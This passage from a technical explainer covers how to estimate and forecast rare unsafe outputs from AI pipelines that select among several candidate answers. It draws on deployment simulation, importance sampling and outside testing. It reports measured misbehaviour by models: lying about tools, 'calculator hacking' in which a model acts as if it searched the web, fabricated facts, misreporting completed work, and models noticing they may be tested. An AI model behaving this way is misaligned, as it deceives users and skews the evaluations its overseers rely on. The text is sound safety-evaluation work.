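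The estimates also changed greatly with ordinary rewording. For one request, the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 in the riskiest of 25 paraphrases. An exact estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other people ask for the same thing in different words. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of their paraphrases to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. This was easier than predicting the risk of entirely new requests, because a random split puts versions of the same request in both groups.

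### Failures that the second model misses

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates much lower probabilities by training the second model to make the chosen event more common. The paper tests the method on two small models and over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events that depended on whether particular tokens appeared, with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. But on the smaller model, estimates for such events using 128 answers each could be wrong by a factor of about 16 in either direction. The events were simple enough for Yang and colleagues to check the true probabilities, which isn't possible for most harmful behaviour.

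The main danger is that the second model learns only some of the ways to fail. Suppose the base policy can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million. The second model fails in the first way half the time but in the second way only once in 100 million answers. A sample of 1,000 answers will almost certainly contain only the first kind of failure, and the estimate will be half the true rate. The weights will look stable, so nobody could detect the problem from the sample. If the second kind appears once, it will have a weight of 100 and raise the estimate to about 10%, about 50,000 times the true rate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stable weights can't show that the second model covers failures nobody has observed.

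Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without using a second one. Their method periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. It can still waste effort or miss failures if the early part of an answer doesn't indicate how it will end.

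*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of direct estimation from forecasting. Direct estimates give the probability of a particular rare event, while Jones and colleagues' method is better suited to predicting when failures might appear as use grows. An evaluator can combine the two methods by directly estimating each test prompt's elicitation probability and then extrapolating to more prompts.

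### From any-of-N to the selected answer

None of these methods includes a scorer, so they can predict an any-of-N rate but not a delivered rate. In the earlier example, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts had an elicitation probability of 1.7%, which gives an any-of-64 rate of 66%. That is only an upper limit on the delivered rate for that prompt.

To predict the delivered rate, the evaluator needs the joint distribution of behaviour and score, which describes how often failures occur at each level of score. If u is the percentile of a failing answer among all the base policy's answers to the same prompt (as a fraction between 0 and 1), the delivered rate is approximately

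p × N × (average of u^(N−1) over failing answers).

Suppose a prompt has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, and half of the failing answers score at the 99th percentile and half at the median. With N = 64, the high-scoring half become 34 times as likely and the others almost disappear, so the delivered rate is about 17 in 100,000. The any-of-64 rate is 64 in 100,000. If all the failing answers scored at the median, the delivered rate would be almost zero, but the elicitation probability and the any-of-64 rate would be unchanged.

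Importance sampling can supply both parts of this calculation. The evaluator runs the pipeline's scorer on every failure from the second model, finds the percentile u of each failure's score in a pool of ordinary answers, and multiplies the failure's weight by N × u^(N−1) before averaging. To include a filter, the evaluator ranks rejected answers below all the others and counts rejected failures as zero. The estimate will be less reliable than the estimate of p, because it may depend on a few high-scoring failures. It will also be far too low if the second model misses the kind of failure that scores highest.

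Forecasting for more prompts needs a similar change. Suppose one prompt has an elicitation probability of 1% but the scorer always ranks its failures last, while another has a probability of 0.01% and the scorer always ranks its failures first. With 64 candidates, the first prompt's delivered rate is practically zero and the second's is 0.64%. If the evaluator fits a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities, those ten might include the first prompt and leave out the second. The evaluator should therefore estimate each prompt's delivered rate before choosing the ten highest. Jones and colleagues tested the straight line only for single answers, so the evaluator would also have to check that it fits the pipeline's rates.

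An outside evaluator who can't see scores or token probabilities has fewer options. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare behaviour from prompts and answers alone, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its method, RARETRAP, generates artificial prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, and searches for similar prompts that produce even more extreme answers. This lets it calculate one small probability as the product of several larger ones. If one in ten prompts passes the first of four thresholds, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next, the probability of passing all four is one in 10,000.

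One could in principle apply the same approach to a whole pipeline, treating it as the model. However, the approach needs a measure of severity that increases gradually. Eshra and colleagues tested it only on excessively long and repetitive answers, with settings that removed randomness from the answers. Their probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, and they warn against reading these probabilities as rates in real use.

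## Testing the pipeline under deployment conditions

How often a model behaves unsafely in real use depends on the prompts people send and on the software that answers them. Before a release, a developer can run that software and use recorded conversations with the previous model as a good substitute for the prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI combines the two.

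### Replaying real conversations

The method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply in an environment as close to the product's as possible.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
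4. Fix a set of grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The simulation covers one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

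Replayed conversations also look less like tests. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about tools. For comparison, they used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", the deliberately hard cases in its system cards.

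When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any of the prompts, so these prompts couldn't predict a change. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change this much. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

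Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that no rate would change from GPT-5.2. The table gives some of the better and worse forecasts, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
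| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted rates more accurately than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It would have shown OpenAI that lying about tools was about to triple, which no record of the old model could show. The team revised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before any team member had looked at the outcomes.

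Across the releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so rarer behaviours need other methods, such as extrapolation.

### An error that came from the test environment

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied a decrease when the rate actually increased.

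To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own users' conversations. Two comparisons then separate the possible causes:

- The two simulations use the same model and software but different conversations. A gap between them comes from changes in what users ask.
- The second simulation and real use have the same model and the same kind of conversations. A gap between them comes from the test environment.

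The largest errors came mostly from the test environment. With a perfect test environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that the tests used a different sampling pipeline from the one that serves users, and they have since corrected this.

The paper doesn't explain how the two pipelines differed. The episode shows how much a mismatch between test and production software can distort a measured rate. It does not measure best-of-N, and nothing in the paper suggests that either pipeline chose among several answers.

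The second simulation is a useful check for any pipeline, including one with a selection step. Before testing a new model, the evaluator runs the current one through the test software on its own recent conversations, then compares the results with its real replies. If the test software leaves out a selection step that strongly affects some behaviour, the rate of that behaviour should differ between the two sets of replies. The check works only for fairly common behaviours. With 100,000 replies in each set, the difference between 2 and 35 incidents is obvious, but the difference between 1 and 2 could easily be chance.

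### Replaying the work of agents

An agent is harder to replay because its actions can affect live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. This simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model then tried to pick the real run from each pair. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated run 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them.

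OpenAI used the method for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, replaying 54,218 internal tasks with the production version of the software around its coding agent, Codex. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. That awareness could make Astra's result look better than it should, but when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% on all tasks.

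### One pool of answers for every N

Replaying conversations provides realistic prompts. For a pipeline that ranks independent answers, the evaluator can combine replay with the stored-pool method. The evaluator draws, scores and labels M answers to each prompt once, then uses them to estimate the delivered rate for every N up to M.

Rank the answers from 1 (lowest score) to M (highest). The answer ranked i wins a batch of N if the batch contains it and the other N − 1 answers all rank below it. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. Then C(i−1, N−1) of the C(M, N) possible batches deliver this answer, and its weight is

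C(i−1, N−1) / C(M, N).

The estimated delivered rate is the sum of the failing answers' weights. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) uses these weights for noisy scores, and *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applies an equivalent formula to generated images.

With M = 256 and N = 16, the top answer has a weight of 16/256, or 6.25%. The second has 5.88%, and an answer in the middle of the ranking has a weight of about one in a million. The top 64 answers account for 99.1% of deliveries. An evaluator who needs results only for N = 16 or more could therefore label just those 64 and be wrong by at most 0.9 percentage points for that pool.

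Suppose three of the 256 answers to the painkiller question recommend a dangerous dose, and the scorer ranks them 2nd, 40th and 200th.

| Candidates per prompt | Estimated delivered rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 2.5% |
| 16 | 6.4% |
| 64 | 18.8% |
| 128 | 25.1% |
| 256 | 0% |

A pool of 256 candidates contains only one batch of 256, and its top answer happened to be harmless, so the last row doesn't mean that 256 candidates are safe. M should therefore be several times the largest N of interest, and the evaluator needs many prompts.

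A judge that grades answers from 1 to 10 will produce many tied scores. If the product breaks ties at random, each tied answer should receive the average weight of its group. Ordinary sorting software would instead favour whichever answers came first in the file.

Full labels take more work, but they remain valid when the provider changes the scorer. Wachi and colleagues reused their labelled answers to compare the Beaver and Skywork reward models. A provider could compare ten scorers on one pool of labelled answers without generating more answers. A new model or system prompt would require a new pool.

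### Filters, the number of candidates and graders

The evaluator should calculate results with the filter on and off. Results with it off show what would happen if the filter failed, and results with it on describe the product. As in the previous section, the evaluator ranks rejected answers below all the others, and counts a rejected winner as a refusal. If the filter rejects R of the M answers, the pipeline refuses the prompt with probability

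C(R, N) / C(M, N).

If the filter rejects 240 of 256 answers, the pipeline refuses 94% of the time with one candidate, 34% with 16 and 0.9% with 64. The evaluator should therefore report the refusal rate alongside the failure rate for each number of candidates.

The most important N to test is the one the product uses. Testing at N = 1 allows comparison with published tests, and testing at a larger N shows what a planned upgrade would do. Some products draw more candidates for harder questions or for customers who pay more. For these products, the evaluator should calculate a rate for each group of prompts at that group's N, then average the rates, weighted by how common each group is. Using the average N for every prompt could hide a high rate among the prompts that receive the most candidates.

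The grader should play no part in selection. One reason, which Shah and Li explain, is that if a judge's scores vary from one reading to the next, reusing the winning score overstates the answer's quality. This is another case of the winner's curse. When the product scores each answer once, the evaluator can remove this bias by scoring the winner again. Scoring it again doesn't remove errors that the judge makes every time, so the evaluator still needs a different grader for safety.

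The evaluator should also have the judge score each answer as many times as it does in the product, since averaging several scores creates a different selector, and not necessarily a better one. Shah and Li give an example with two candidates in which averaging two scores picks the better candidate less often than using a single score.

Finally, the margin of error should depend mainly on the number of prompts. Suppose a pipeline fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the others, an average of 1%. A test with 200 prompts and 256 answers to each would have a margin of about one percentage point either way. Treating the 51,200 answers as independent would wrongly shrink that margin to less than a tenth of a point. Labelling only one answer per prompt saves work but makes the estimate less precise as the number of candidates, N, grows. In a simulated example by Schweisthal and colleagues,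 the average width of the confidence interval rose from 0.05 with 8 candidates to 0.46 with 256.

### Pipelines that have to run in full

The pool works because any N of its answers can stand in for a fresh batch. This fails for tree search, and for agents that see the scores of earlier attempts, because a pool of any size contains none of the later candidates. Wachi and colleagues suggest that repeatedly steering towards high scores in such systems could also amplify a filter's errors more strongly.

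The same applies when a final model merges several answers into a new one, because the merged text isn't in the pool. For all these systems, the evaluator has to run the complete process at the product's real budget and grade the final output. Each full run counts as one observation, so a test with 1,000 prompts may need thousands of long runs. Replayed conversations can supply the starting points, and simulated tools can keep an agent from acting on live systems.

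Some pipelines fall between the two cases. A product might draw four answers under one set of instructions and four under another, then rank all eight. The answers are still independent, but eight random answers from a mixed pool won't always include four from each set of instructions. The evaluator can instead keep a separate pool for each set and form batches with four answers from each pool.

### Training the model to imitate selection

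A developer can avoid the mismatch by training the model to produce in one attempt the kind of answer that best-of-N would have selected, then releasing it without the scorer. Ordinary tests of single answers from the trained model then cover what users receive, as long as the product adds no other selection or filtering.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method of this kind in *BOND* (2024), short for best-of-N distillation. It adjusts the model until the distribution of its single answers is close to the best-of-N distribution. They wanted best-of-N quality without generating N answers every time. *BoNBoN Alignment* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) has the same goal and trains on both the best and the worst answer in each batch.

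Imitation makes the scorer's faults easier to find, though it doesn't correct them. A model that perfectly imitated the worst painkiller pipeline would recommend a dangerous dose in 47% of its single answers, so even a short test on that question would almost certainly reveal the problem.

The developer has to test the model after this training, because results for the original model no longer apply. The training can have a stronger effect than a small N suggests, because repeated rounds compound. BOND's iterative version relies on this, and ten rounds of perfectly imitating best-of-2 would be equivalent to best-of-1,024. Real training is imperfect, so the trained model could produce some failures even more than 1,024 times as often as the original. Selecting among the trained model's answers also compounds the effect. If a model already imitates best-of-16, choosing the best of four of its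 answers with the same scorer is equivalent to best-of-64 from the original model, so a provider that adds a new ranking step to the trained model needs to test the combination.

*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) uses training for the opposite purpose, to prepare a model for a product that will select among its answers. The training rewards the quality of the selected answer, so the model can give some poor answers without penalty as long as another in the batch is good. Tests of its single answers would be an especially poor guide to how the product behaves.

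### What outsiders can test

People outside the company rarely have access to its conversations, its scorer or the model's weights, but they can send prompts to the finished product and grade the replies. Any selection happens before they see a reply, so they can measure the delivered rate without knowing N. They should use the same interface as the users they are concerned about, because a developer API may have different filters.

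Testers can get realistic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with three OpenAI models. The forecasts based on these replays were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

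*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this analysis to more models. The tests ran with OpenAI's full safety system in place, so the rates describe deployed products. Grading without the models' reasoning, as an outsider would have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The data worked much less well for behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting completed work, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so it contains little that resembles a long task.

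Public conversations can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings closely matched. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also from OpenAI, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

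Outsiders can also test whether an interface still serves the model they expect. *Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the interface and one from a trusted copy of the model. If both come from the same distribution, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers from the same set. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting the model changes tried in the paper. Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024, and 11 gave answers from a different distribution than Meta's published weights produce.

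Nobody outside the developer has a trusted copy of a closed model, so an evaluator could instead save answers at the time of a safety test and compare them with later ones. This might reveal a new ranking step or a change of model, but a difference doesn't show whether the product has become more dangerous. Finding no difference is weak evidence about rare failures. If a change affected one answer in 1,000, a sample of 250 would contain no affected answers 78% of the time.

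### What a test report should state

Someone who has to decide whether a test applies to a product needs the following information:

- **Configuration:** the completed pipeline inventory for the test, with every known difference from the product.
- **Number of candidates:** N in the test and in the product, how it varies between users or prompts, and the size of the pool if the evaluator used one.
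- **Prompts:** how many there were, where they came from and when, and whether someone chose them for being difficult.
- **Type of rate:** whether it describes single answers, at least one of N, or the delivered answer. Ideally the report gives the single-answer and delivered rates for the same prompts.
- **Refusals and fallbacks:** how often each occurred, and whether the failure rate is a share of all prompts or only of answered ones.
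- **Grading:** who or what judged the answers, how often people who checked a sample disagreed, and whether the grader or a close relative also took part in selection.
- **Uncertainty:** a margin of error based on the number of prompts, with an upper limit where the test found no failures.
- **Feedback and tools:** for search or agents, the budget of each run, and which tools were real or simulated.
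- **Match with production:** how closely the test software reproduced known failure rates for a model already in use.
- **Forecast:** the rates the developer expects in real use, the date it fixed them, and the measured rates after release.
- **Expiry:** which changes to the model, scorer, filters or N would lead the developer to repeat the test.
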